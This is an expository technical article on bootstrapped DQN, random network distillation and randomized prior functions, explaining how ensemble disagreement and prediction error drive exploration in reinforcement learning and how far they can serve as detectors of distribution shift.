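# Bootstrapped DQN and random network distillation as exploration methods and as detectors of distribution shift

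## Why would exploration and shift detection share a signal?

Bootstrapped DQN and random network distillation (RND) are two methods for making reinforcement-learning agents explore parts of their environment they have not yet learned about. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that trains several estimates of the same quantity and acts on one of them at a time. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which trains one neural network to copy another, random one and rewards the agent wherever the copy is poor. The disagreement among bootstrapped DQN's estimates and the copying error in RND both tend to be high on inputs unlike the training data. Engineers also want such a signal for detecting distribution shift, because a trained system can fail badly, and without any outward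 sign, once its surroundings stop resembling its training.

### States, rewards and Q-values

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

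*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents test environments small enough to follow by hand. The agent moves left, right, up or down, one cell at a time, on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. It loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. In the "lava world" environment, a bridge crosses a lake of lava that lies in the agent's way. Suppose the agent is safely across and the goal is three steps to the right. How good is it to move right?

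The *Q-value* answers this. It is the expected discounted future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the step into the goal gives a total reward of 50, moving right is worth 50 from the cell beside the goal, −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44 from the cell before it, and −1 + 0.9 × 44 = 38.6 from where the agent stands. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value at every step.

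A table can hold the Q-values of a small grid. It cannot hold one for every possible screen of a video game, so a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates them with a neural network. The agent stores each experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer*, and training draws past experiences from the buffer at random. For each one, it nudges the network's estimate towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

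where $s'$ is the next state and $\theta^-$ are the parameters of a *delayed target network*, a copy of the main network that DQN refreshes only every so many steps. Without the delay, each update would also move the target it was aiming at. If the network currently outputs 30 for moving right from the middle cell, and the delayed copy outputs 50 for the cell after it, the target is 44 and the estimate goes up.

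All the evidence for these estimates comes from the buffer, but the network outputs a Q-value for any state, including states unlike anything in the buffer. The number alone doesn't show whether a Q-value of 44 is well supported or a wild guess.

### Exploring when rewards are rare

DQN agents usually explore with ε-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action occasionally. This works tolerably when rewards are frequent but can fail completely when they are rare. If the only reward is at the end of a corridor and takes twenty consecutive steps to the right, an agent choosing left or right at random with equal probability reaches it in about one attempt in a million. Burda and colleagues give the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. According to Osband and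 colleagues, DQN gets no reward in that game in 200 million frames.

One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, a heuristic from the 1930s for gambling problems. For example, an agent might be choosing between two slot machines. Long play has established that machine A pays out half the time, while the agent has tried machine B twice and lost both times. If every payout rate for B was equally likely at the start, there is still one chance in eight that B is the better machine. Thompson sampling draws a payout rate for B at random, weighting each rate by its probability given the results so far. The agent plays B if that rate is above one half and A otherwise, so it tries B about one time in eight. After ten straight losses on B, the chance falls to 1 in 2,048, so the agent almost stops trying B without needing a separate rule to reduce exploration.

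In reinforcement learning, an agent that explores this way draws a whole value function and has to keep it for many steps, because redrawing at every step brings back much of the dithering. Bootstrapped DQN approximates this with several output branches, or *heads*, on a shared network. Each head learns its own Q-values, and the agent follows one head for an entire episode.

The other main remedy is an *exploration bonus*. The agent trains on $r_t=e_t+i_t$, where $e_t$ is the environment's reward and $i_t$ is a bonus for novelty. On a small grid, the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. The bonus is then 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counts are little use in a video game, where most screens occur at most once. RND replaces the count with a prediction error, because neural networks make smaller errors on examples similar to those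 they trained on.

### Ignorance and chance

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks with more of it. Someone who has never tossed a particular coin does not know whether it is fair, but a hundred tosses are typically enough to estimate its chance of heads to within about five percentage points, and ten thousand to within half a point. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness of the world itself, such as the outcome of a fair coin's next toss, which stays fifty-fifty however many tosses came before.

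An agent that mistakes randomness for novelty wastes time exploring noise. In the "noisy TV" problem that Burda and colleagues describe, an agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict its next observation will keep watching a television that shows static, because static never becomes predictable. A shift detector built on the same prediction error would keep flagging coin tosses as unfamiliar, even after seeing thousands of them.

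The distinction also matters for risk-averse agents. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests a DQN variant on a cliff-side grid where the most rewarding route crosses windy tiles and the wind may blow the agent off. Agents that penalise aleatoric uncertainty learn to take the safe route. A version with a biased estimator that overstated aleatoric uncertainty took longer to find that route and fell more often in the process.

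### From a score to an alarm

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or dynamics a system trained on and those it meets in use. In the lava world, Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow (a descendant of DQN), then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. Average return in the changed world was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Neither agent had a mechanism for detecting that the map had changed.

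*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the part of the problem that changes: the starting state, the dynamics, the reward, the observation, or the way the policy runs. In its grid task, the dynamics shift makes stationary obstacles move one cell per step, and the reward shift cuts the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1. A novelty score computed from observations cannot detect the reward shift if the trained policy stays the same, because the agent sees just what it saw before. The score may also miss the moving obstacles if each single frame looks ordinary.

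An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when the training distribution would rarely or never produce it, and OOD detection means flagging such inputs. To turn a score into a detector, we choose a *threshold* and flag every input that scores above it. Suppose five familiar inputs score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD inputs score 4, 5, 7 and 9. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four OOD inputs but also flags one of the five familiar inputs, a *false-alarm rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm but misses half the OOD inputs.

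To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the *AUROC*, the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random familiar one. The nine inputs make twenty such pairs, and the OOD input has the higher score in eighteen, so the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC holds only for the OOD cases the researchers included, which may be easier to detect than the ones that turn up in use. A detector with a good AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. For example, a robot that checks its input ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% would stop needlessly 360 times an hour.

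Exploration and shift detection can share a signal because both use a score that falls on inputs like those seen in training and stays high on others. An exploring agent goes where the score is high and gathers data there, and training on that data lowers the score. For detection, engineers freeze the networks that compute the score after training and monitor the score in use. A high score then means that training did not cover the input, and the system can slow down or call a person.

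Neither half of that requirement is guaranteed. *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2023), which tests RND as a measure of a trained controller's reliability, finds that the gap between RND's two networks depends on their random initial parameters, and that the score can drop on unknown states by chance. During exploration, this means missing one opportunity among many, but a shift detector that misses an unknown state has failed at its only purpose.

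### Early suggestions of a safety use

Osband and colleagues suggest a safety use for bootstrapped DQN in the paper that introduced it. They propose letting the heads vote on each action and treating the spread of votes as a measure of uncertainty. Unlike ordinary DQN, they write, bootstrapped DQN "can know what it doesn't know", and where a poorly understood action is dangerous "this could be crucial". Their support is a video of Atari games in which the heads agree at clearly crucial moments and differ at less important ones. This is weak evidence that the votes could serve as an alarm, because the heads were playing the games they had trained on. Votes also split when two actions are about equally good, so a split may not reflect ignorance.

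Safety researchers picked up bootstrapped DQN within months. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift. They want a system under distribution shift to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. They cite bootstrapped DQN three times. They say its uncertainty estimates, along with those from a rival technique called dropout, "could be incorporated" into reinforcement learning that avoids risk. They are more guarded about distribution shift, saying it "seems worthwhile to better understand" whether bootstrapping can estimate performance on new data in practice, since neural networks break some of the conditions under which statisticians normally use it. In the remaining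 citation, they warn that an agent that explores coherently over long stretches might do more harm than one acting at random, because a consistently bad plan can be more insidious than scattered bad moves.

Uptake after that was patchier than one might expect. In discussing the lava world, Leike and colleagues say that deep agents could benefit from better uncertainty estimates, citing a thesis on uncertainty in deep learning and a paper co-authored by Osband on "noisy networks", an exploration method. They do not cite Bootstrapped DQN, and RND did not yet exist. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) discuss safe learning through detectors that learn to recognise catastrophic actions from human labels or the agent's own accidents, but that discussion mentions neither method.

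*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes closest to stating the shared idea, but applies it to a *reward model*, a component that learns from human feedback what to reward. During training, good uncertainty estimates would show which states are most informative to ask a human about. In use, they would let the agent defer to a human or act cautiously on inputs unlike its training data. The paper calls ensembles (several models trained on the same task from different random starts) a very strong baseline, but the passage doesn't mention bootstrapped DQN or RND. It also says that handling OOD states reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide at the time.

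*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) combined bootstrapping with dropout in a policy for steering around pedestrians. In simulation, the policy acted more cautiously near pedestrians who moved in unfamiliar ways than a policy without uncertainty estimates did. The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists anomaly detectors as a crucial tool for organisations that run hazardous systems. It adds that operators will also want to know how an anomaly arose, but they cannot learn this from a high score alone.

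Ensembles are still the baseline that new methods try to beat. *SEVI* (2026) trains a single network to predict whether a robot's behaviour will turn out unsafe and how uncertain that prediction is. On a block-plucking task under shifted conditions, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.80, compared with 0.66 for a critic with no uncertainty estimate. On inserting a USB plug, it was 0.74, compared with 0.58. Its accuracy was only "comparable to or better" than that of ensembles of separately trained critics. The clearer gain over ensembles was in computation, since an ensemble has to train and run every member.

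## How does bootstrapped DQN explore?

Bootstrapped DQN follows a single head in each episode, so the agent's behaviour varies between episodes where the heads' estimates differ and becomes more consistent as the estimates converge. The source of these differences affects whether they lead to good exploration and whether they could also help detect distribution shift. In the 2016 Atari experiments, the resampling that gives the method its name was not the source.

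### The algorithm

The $K$ heads start from different random weights, and each outputs one Q-value per action. Training runs in a loop:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a head $k$, each with probability $1/K$.
2. At every step until the episode ends, it takes the action with the highest $Q_k$.
3. It stores each experience in the replay buffer along with a *mask*, a row of $K$ zeros and ones. A head trains on the experience only if its entry in the mask is 1.
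4. Every few steps, it draws a batch of past experiences and updates the heads.

For experience $t$ and head $k$, the update is

$$g_t^k=m_t^k\,\bigl(y_t^k-Q_k(s_t,a_t;\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta Q_k(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

where $m_t^k$ is the head's mask entry. The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q_k$ is the direction that raises the head's Q-value, the bracket sets the sign and size of the move, and a mask entry of 0 cancels it. The target $y_t^k$ is the usual DQN target, except that each head has its own delayed target network. Osband and colleagues use the "Double DQN" form of the target, in which the current head picks the next action and its delayed copy supplies the value.

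In the lava-world example, an estimate of 30 for moving right from the middle cell rose towards a target of 44. Suppose that estimate belongs to head 1, while head 2 outputs 35 for the same move and its delayed copy gives the next cell a value of 20. Head 2's target is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, so its estimate falls. The same experience moves the two estimates in opposite directions, so differences between heads can persist, or even grow for a while, when they train on the same data.

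The masks imitate the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeatedly draws $n$ points at random with replacement from a dataset of $n$ points and recomputes an estimate on each resample. Some points appear more than once in a resample and others not at all. The spread of the estimates shows how much they depend on which data were collected. Resampling this way is awkward when the replay buffer keeps growing, so bootstrapped DQN instead sets each head's mask entry to 1 independently with probability $p$. In the experiments, one draw covers a whole episode, and with $p=0.5$ each head trains on about half of the episodes. The buffer stores the masks, so a head never trains on an episode for which its entry is 0.

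### Crossing a long chain

To test exploration, Osband and colleagues use a chain of $N$ states. The agent starts in the second state from the left and moves left or right for $N+9$ steps. The left end gives a small reward and the right end gives a much larger one. The agent collects the maximum total reward of 10 only by heading right from the start. They count the chain as learned after 100 episodes with this maximum reward.

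For any *shallow* exploration strategy, one that does not carry a plan across many steps, the paper gives a conservative lower bound on the expected learning time of

$$99+2^{N-11}\ \text{episodes}.$$

The power of two is the number of episodes until the first success, and the 99 is the number of further successes needed. At $N=31$ the bound is 1,048,675 episodes. The experiments allowed each algorithm 2,000 episodes, and the bound first exceeds this limit at $N=22$.

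The bound rests on *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014), which analyses a similar chain whose only reward is at the far right. Until the agent first reaches the reward, all its value estimates are zero, so it has no best action to favour and moves at random. The expected time to first reach the reward therefore doubles with each added state.

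Bootstrapped DQN escapes because its heads' initial value estimates are not all zero. Suppose the agent has never gone beyond state 5, and all ten heads assign a value of 0.1 to staying at the left end. Nine heads estimate the value of moving right from state 5 as near zero, but the tenth estimates it as 1 because of its initial weights. Training propagates this estimate to earlier states through the head's own target network. With $\gamma=0.99$, the head's value for moving right becomes 0.99 in state 4, 0.98 in state 3 and 0.97 in state 2, all well above 0.1. In about one episode in ten, the agent draws this head and moves right until it reaches state 6. If the head's values for state 6 are near zero, further training lowers its estimate for moving right from state 5. If any head overestimates the value of moving right from state 6, the process repeats from there.

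To advance along a long chain, the agent needs only one head that overvalues the next untried step, because whatever the agent finds there goes into the common buffer and all the heads can learn from it. No head has to start with the complete policy of always moving right, which would be exponentially unlikely. If each of ten heads had an independent even chance of overvaluing an untried action, the chance that none did would be 1 in 1,024. Real heads are less independent because they share layers.

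Adding heads brings diminishing returns. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) analyses a later version of the method that adds a fixed random function, called a prior function, to each head. In this version, the expected boost to the most optimistic of $K$ heads grows roughly with $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, so going from 10 heads to 100 raises it by only about 40%. Osband and colleagues likewise found that a small number of heads gave most of the benefit on the Atari game *Breakout*.

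Now suppose the agent redraws its head at every step. Getting from state 2 to state 6 takes four moves to the right, and the chance of drawing the optimistic head four times in a row is 1 in 10,000. Even if half the heads favoured moving right in every state, the chance of making the 29 consecutive right moves needed in a chain of 31 states would be about 1 in 540 million. If the heads instead vote on each action, nine heads outvote the optimistic one, so the agent never takes the untried step. Osband and colleagues ran both variants with the same network, and neither explored the chain effectively.

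The experiment had only three runs per chain length, and the state encoding may have helped the agent. The main results use a "thermometer" encoding, in which state 4 of 6 appears as 111100, so states further right produce larger inputs. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem in River Swim, a task in which the large reward is upstream. Randomly initialised networks often output higher values for higher inputs, so the usual numbering of positions favours the correct action and makes bootstrapped DQN look better than it is. Wahab et al. reversed the numbering to remove this advantage. In the 2016 chain, a "one-hot" encoding (000100 for the same state) removes the larger inputs, and eight of ten runs still learned the best policy within 2,000 episodes. Generalisation from the thermometer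 encoding therefore helped somewhat but cannot explain the whole result.

### Posterior sampling and RLSVI

In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call exploration *deep* when it considers what an action lets the agent learn later as well as what it reveals immediately. In their example, a diver starts at the top left of an $N\times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, choosing left or right each time. A chest at the bottom right is equally likely to hold treasure, which gives a reward of $1$, or a bomb, which gives $-1$. Each move to the right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$.

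A diver who seeks information only one step ahead never reaches the chest. Once she knows which action moves her right from the first cell, she learns nothing new by repeating it and receives a small penalty, so she stops. Random moves find the chest after about $2^N$ episodes. A diver who uses Thompson sampling draws "treasure" or "bomb" at even odds before each episode and acts as if the draw were true until the episode ends. She heads for the chest in about half of the episodes and can expect to learn the best policy within $2N$ episodes. For $N=50$, that is 100 episodes, compared with more than a quadrillion for random moves.

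The *posterior* is the probability of each possibility given the data so far. Drawing from it is easy with one chest and two possibilities. For the general case, PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning) draws a complete model of the environment from the posterior, solves it and follows the solution for one episode. Solving such a model is usually infeasible in large environments.

The 2014 paper introduced *randomized least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI), which draws a value function directly. One version adds random noise to every reward in the agent's data, fits a value function to the noisy data and follows it for an episode. The noise makes the draws vary most where data is scarce. Noise with variance 1 shifts an action's estimated value by about 1 if the agent has tried the action once, but by only about 0.1 after a hundred tries, because the noise mostly averages out.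 In ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise, fitting to suitably perturbed data (with a random draw from the prior as well) gives an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. The samples are no longer exact in value learning because its targets involve a maximum over actions.

RLSVI computes values backwards from the end of the episode and has to use the same noise throughout. If it drew new noise at each stage, optimistic and pessimistic errors about a distant state would partly cancel as they propagated back, and the agent would have less incentive to travel there. The stored masks play a similar role in bootstrapped DQN by keeping the differences between heads fixed over time.

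With a separate table entry for each state and action, RLSVI comes with guarantees. They concern *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves that over $L$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AL}\right)$$

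where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. Since the total grows only with the square root of $L$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For ε-greedy, the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Bootstrapped DQN is similar but replaces the linear function or table with a neural network and the Gaussian noise with masks, and it keeps $K$ estimates in training instead of fitting a new one before each episode. These proofs do not cover it. Osband and colleagues argue from the linear case that it should work well if the heads are optimistic enough on average, or at least as spread out as the correct posterior. They also have some direct evidence from a noisier chain, where moves to the right succeed only half the time. Bootstrapped DQN did about as well there as PSRL, even though only PSRL had the exact table of states. The condition only sets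 a minimum for the spread. Heads that differ too much would waste some episodes during exploration, but they would cause false alarms in a detector built on them.

Wahab and colleagues removed all rewards from the diver's grid and counted how many states each method visited in 10,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions visited every state on grids of size 30 and 35 but not on larger ones. An agent moving at random would reach the far corner of the size-30 grid about once in a billion episodes, so visiting every state there shows deep exploration. Wahab and colleagues' own method, which explores using errors in learning random value functions, visited every state on all the grid sizes they tried.

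### The Atari experiments

The 2016 Atari tests covered 49 games, with $K=10$ heads and 200 million training frames per game. The heads shared the convolutional layers, which process the image, and each had its own later layers. Training took less than 20% longer than for DQN. On average, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster. Its best scores were no better overall than Double DQN's. In the paper's results table, it beats Double DQN in 24 games, loses in 24 and ties in *Pong*.

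In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where DQN never found a reward, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key and its reward after 20 million frames but did not properly learn from the experience. Its best evaluation score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human player. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* suggests that a training method that replays rare, informative experiences more often might have helped.

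Factors besides deep exploration may have contributed to the faster learning. The agents also took random actions during training, with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps. In addition, the gradients from all ten heads add up in the shared layers, which raises the effective learning rate there unless the gradients are scaled down. On a measure of reward collected over the first 20 million frames, averaged over 14 games, DQN scored 0.35. Bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41 with the gradients divided by $K$ and 0.62 without this scaling. Much of the early gain therefore appeared only when the shared layers learned faster.

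Bootstrapped DQN's scores are also hard to attribute to exploration, because its ten heads voted during evaluation. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro et al., 2024) trained bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games and tested the heads both singly and by vote. Single heads did worse than Double DQN in most games. They also did significantly worse than Double DQN in most of the games where the voting ensemble beat it, so the gain came mainly from voting, which has little to do with exploration. Lin and colleagues attribute the single heads' poor results to each head generating only a tenth of the experience and having to learn the rest from the other heads' behaviour. The heads shared no layers in these runs, which makes the problem worse than in the original design. Lin and colleagues also caution that wider exploration may still have helped, but that the harder learning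 problem may have hidden the benefit.

### A bootstrap without resampling

Varying $p$ hardly changed the results in Atari, although Osband and colleagues had expected the masks to matter. Every setting beat DQN. A head with $p=0.5$ learns from only half of every batch and needs about twice as many updates, so they set $p=1$ to save computation. Every mask entry was then 1 and every head trained on all the data, which they describe in a footnote as an ensemble with no bootstrapping.

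Resampling would have made disagreement between the heads depend on the amount of data. Suppose an agent has played a slot machine twice, winning once and losing once. With $p=1$ and enough training, every head estimates a payout rate of 0.5, so the heads can agree as closely after two plays as after two thousand. With $p=0.5$ and a separate mask for each play, on average a quarter of the heads train only on the win and estimate 1, a quarter train only on the loss and estimate 0, a quarter train on both, and a quarter train on neither and stay at their initial values. After two thousand plays with the same masking, all the heads' estimates are close to the true rate.

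In Atari, the heads' disagreement had to come from something other than resampling. "Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" suggests the heads' random initial weights and their separate target networks, which can turn small initial differences into larger ones. It also suggests that resampling would have added little, because the games are deterministic and recorded outcomes contain no noise for a resample to vary. And since DQN changes its behaviour slowly, heads with $p=0.5$ would have filled their halves of the memory with nearly identical data anyway. These are conjectures, and the paper calls for more research on when sharing data matters. In a small regression task with noisy data, the same authors found resampling essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates.

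This is the paper's most important finding for anyone reusing the heads as a detector. The spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data estimates how much the answer would change with different data. The spread of the Atari heads can't be interpreted this way, because it reflects their initial weights and how training changed them, and it has no guaranteed relation to how unfamiliar a state is. Heads with different random initial weights can still agree on states without data, which is why later versions add prior functions.

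Much of the later evidence has the same limitation. Wahab and colleagues, in their Atari tests, and Lin and colleagues both gave all heads the same data, as the original did. Results reported for "bootstrapped DQN" therefore often describe an ensemble whose heads differ only in their random initial weights and their targets.

### Two ways to read disagreement

Engineers can measure how far the heads disagree in a state by the *variance of their Q-values* for an action,

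$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(Q_k(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average over heads. They can also look only at which action each head rates highest and measure how the votes split. A common choice is the *vote entropy*, $-\sum_a v_a\log_2 v_a$, where $v_a$ is the share of heads voting for action $a$. It is 0 when the heads are unanimous and 1 when they divide evenly between two actions.

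The two measures can give opposite results. In this invented example, four heads give values for moving left and right in two states:

| | Head 1 (left / right) | Head 2 (left / right) | Head 3 (left / right) | Head 4 (left / right) | Variance, each action | Votes (left–right) | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 / 12 | 30 / 32 | 50 / 52 | 70 / 72 | 500 | 0–4 | 0 |
| State B | 40.0 / 40.2 | 40.2 / 40.0 | 40.1 / 40.3 | 40.3 / 40.1 | 0.0125 | 2–2 | 1 |

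In state A, every head votes to move right, but their estimates of the return range from 12 to 72. If low values mean lava, the state could be dangerous, but an alarm based on split votes would not go off. In state B, the heads split evenly between two actions whose values differ by 0.2 points, so the same alarm would go off even though the choice hardly matters.

During exploration, the heads' different values for state A still affect behaviour before the agent gets there. Suppose the agent can either enter state A or take a known route worth 40. Heads 1 and 2 assign a higher value to the known route and heads 3 and 4 to state A, so their votes split. Deep exploration arises because values propagate backward from later states to earlier ones, so that uncertainty about a distant state leads the heads to choose different actions on the way to it. An agent that ends up in state A because its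 surroundings have changed may never have faced that earlier choice.

Variance depends on the scale of the rewards, so a threshold that suits one task can't be reused in another. Vote entropy needs no rescaling, but Lin and colleagues found that in four Atari games it fell as the heads shared more layers, so it partly reflects the design of the network.

In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) wanted a measure that stays low in cases like state B. They converted each head's Q-values into action probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the heads' probabilities differ. Two heads with values (1, 0) and (0, 1) vote for different actions, as do two heads with values (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), but the divergence is about 0.11 for the first pair and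 0.001 for the second. In state A it is exactly zero, because a softmax depends only on the differences between actions, and every head rates right 2 points above left. The divergence therefore measures disagreement about which action to take, but not uncertainty about whether any action will end well.

Chen and colleagues used the divergence to decide when a learning agent should ask an expert for help. On four simulated control tasks, with other trained agents as the experts, this agent needed 6 to 19% fewer steps to solve the task than one that asked at random moments. The gain is modest, but it shows that the heads' disagreement can identify useful moments to ask for help during training. As evidence that disagreement could serve as an alarm for distribution shift, the result has the same weakness as the Atari videos, because the heads were working on the task they trained on.

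Later algorithms mostly use the heads' Q-values rather than their votes, and they do so in opposite ways. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), SUNRISE adds the standard deviation of the heads' Q-values to their mean, which favours actions on which the heads disagree. EDAC learns from a fixed dataset, so it cannot test its estimates by trying actions. It takes the lowest of up to 50 estimates, which steers it away from actions on which the estimates disagree.

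## Why do ensembles sometimes agree without data?

Heads that differ only in their initial weights and targets can agree in states the agent has never visited, and resampling does not always prevent this. For example, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that resampling cannot help when the agent has never received a reward.

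### All rewards zero

Suppose an agent has explored part of a maze and every reward so far has been 0. Any resample of these rewards contains only zeros, so resampling cannot make the heads differ. Their separate targets don't help either, because if a head outputs 0 for every state and action, its target is 0 + γ × 0 = 0 and its error is zero, so training doesn't change it. Heads can easily end up outputting 0 everywhere, because the same weights produce the outputs for visited and unvisited states, and training the outputs for visited states toward zero can push the others toward zero too. Exploration in the long chain depended on one head overvaluing the next untried step, but in the maze, training can erase that overestimate before the agent acts on it.

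Osband and colleagues illustrate the problem with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The label is zero at the first ten points and positive at the last. In a plain ensemble of small networks that differ only in initial weights, the members fit the points and barely disagree anywhere, even far outside the range of the data. The members of a bootstrapped ensemble disagree widely to the right of the data, because some resamples include the positive point and others don't. To the left, where every resample contains only zeros, they agree almost perfectly.

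Such an ensemble gives an exploring agent no direction, since every head values every action at 0. It is even less useful for detecting shift, because its variance is 0 both in an unvisited state and in a state visited ten thousand times, so no threshold can separate them.

The same problem can occur when all the labels share a value other than zero. Suppose an ensemble predicts whether a warehouse robot will complete a delivery, and it was trained on 10,000 deliveries that all succeeded. Every resample contains only successes, so all the members may predict success even in a warehouse full of smoke. Systems that work well tend to produce such uniform records.

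### Adding a fixed random function

The remedy is to give each member a *prior function*, a randomly initialised network that never trains:

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a)$$

Here $f_k$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ is the prior function and $\beta$ sets the prior's scale. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum $f_k + \beta p_k$ fits the data, and the agent uses this sum to choose actions and compute targets. The rest of the algorithm is the same as bootstrapped DQN. For the sum to be zero everywhere, $f_k$ would now have to equal $-\beta p_k$ in every state, but training pushes it towards that value only in visited states.

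In the following invented example, three members estimate the value of one action in three states, with $\beta=1$. The agent has visited only state A, where the true value is 0. For simplicity, the correction that each $f_k$ learns in A carries over unchanged to B and C.

| | Prior in A | Learned correction | Q in A | Prior in B | Q in B | Prior in C | Q in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
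| Member 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Member 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | | | 0 | | 6 | | 0.016 |

In state A, the corrections cancel the priors exactly, so the members agree. In state B, the priors take different values and the same corrections no longer cancel them, so the members disagree. An agent that samples member 1 goes to B because member 1 predicts a value of 3 there, although the agent has never seen a reward.

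The agent has never visited state C either, but the priors take nearly the same values there as in A, so the corrections almost cancel them again and the ensemble members nearly agree. Their agreement is reasonable if C is similar to A. But if C is dangerous in some way that hardly changes the random networks' outputs, a detector will still miss the danger.

### When the spread is exactly right

In linear regression, this recipe samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, as RLSVI does. The conditions are that predictions have the form $x^\top\theta$, that the weights $\theta$ have a Gaussian prior with variance $\lambda$ in each direction, and that each label carries independent Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. For each member, draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every label to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

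$$\tilde\theta+\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_i\bigl(\tilde y_i-x_i^\top(\tilde\theta+\theta)\bigr)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

The first $\tilde\theta$ plays the part of the prior function, and the minimisation finds the trained correction.

The simplest case is a single unknown number with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and $n$ noisy measurements, each with noise variance 1. Each member's answer works out as

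$$\frac{\tilde\theta+\tilde y_1+\dots+\tilde y_n}{n+1}$$

and the variance across members is $1/(n+1)$, which is also the posterior variance. It is 1 before any data, 0.5 after one measurement and 0.01 after 99. After one measurement, the prior draw and the added label noise each contribute half of the variance. An ensemble that leaves out either is overconfident.

Deep Q-learning does not meet these conditions, so Osband and colleagues present the result only as a sanity check, which several popular methods fail. They rely on experiments for the rest of their evidence.

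### Comparisons with other methods

Their main test is a version of the diver's grid in which the chest always holds treasure. One of the two actions moves the agent right, and which one varies at random from cell to cell, so the agent cannot succeed by learning to repeat one action. They tested grids of size 5 to 60 with 20 ensemble members, five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes.

All the bootstrapped ensembles beat ε-greedy, but only the ensemble with prior functions scaled well to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the grid size, whereas learning time with random moves grows exponentially. Pulling each member's weights towards their random initial values hardly helped, although this is equivalent to a prior function in the linear case. The suggested explanation is that a penalty on the weights has little control over the outputs of a large network. An agent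 with a bonus based on exact visit counts also did much worse than the ensemble with prior functions.

*Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units in a network and treats the spread of the resulting predictions as uncertainty. It failed on large grids even after tuning. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so the estimated uncertainty is the same after one observation as after a thousand identical ones. An agent that uses dropout to choose between two slot machines never stops playing the worse one, because dropout always has a fixed chance of switching off the units behind the better machine's estimate.

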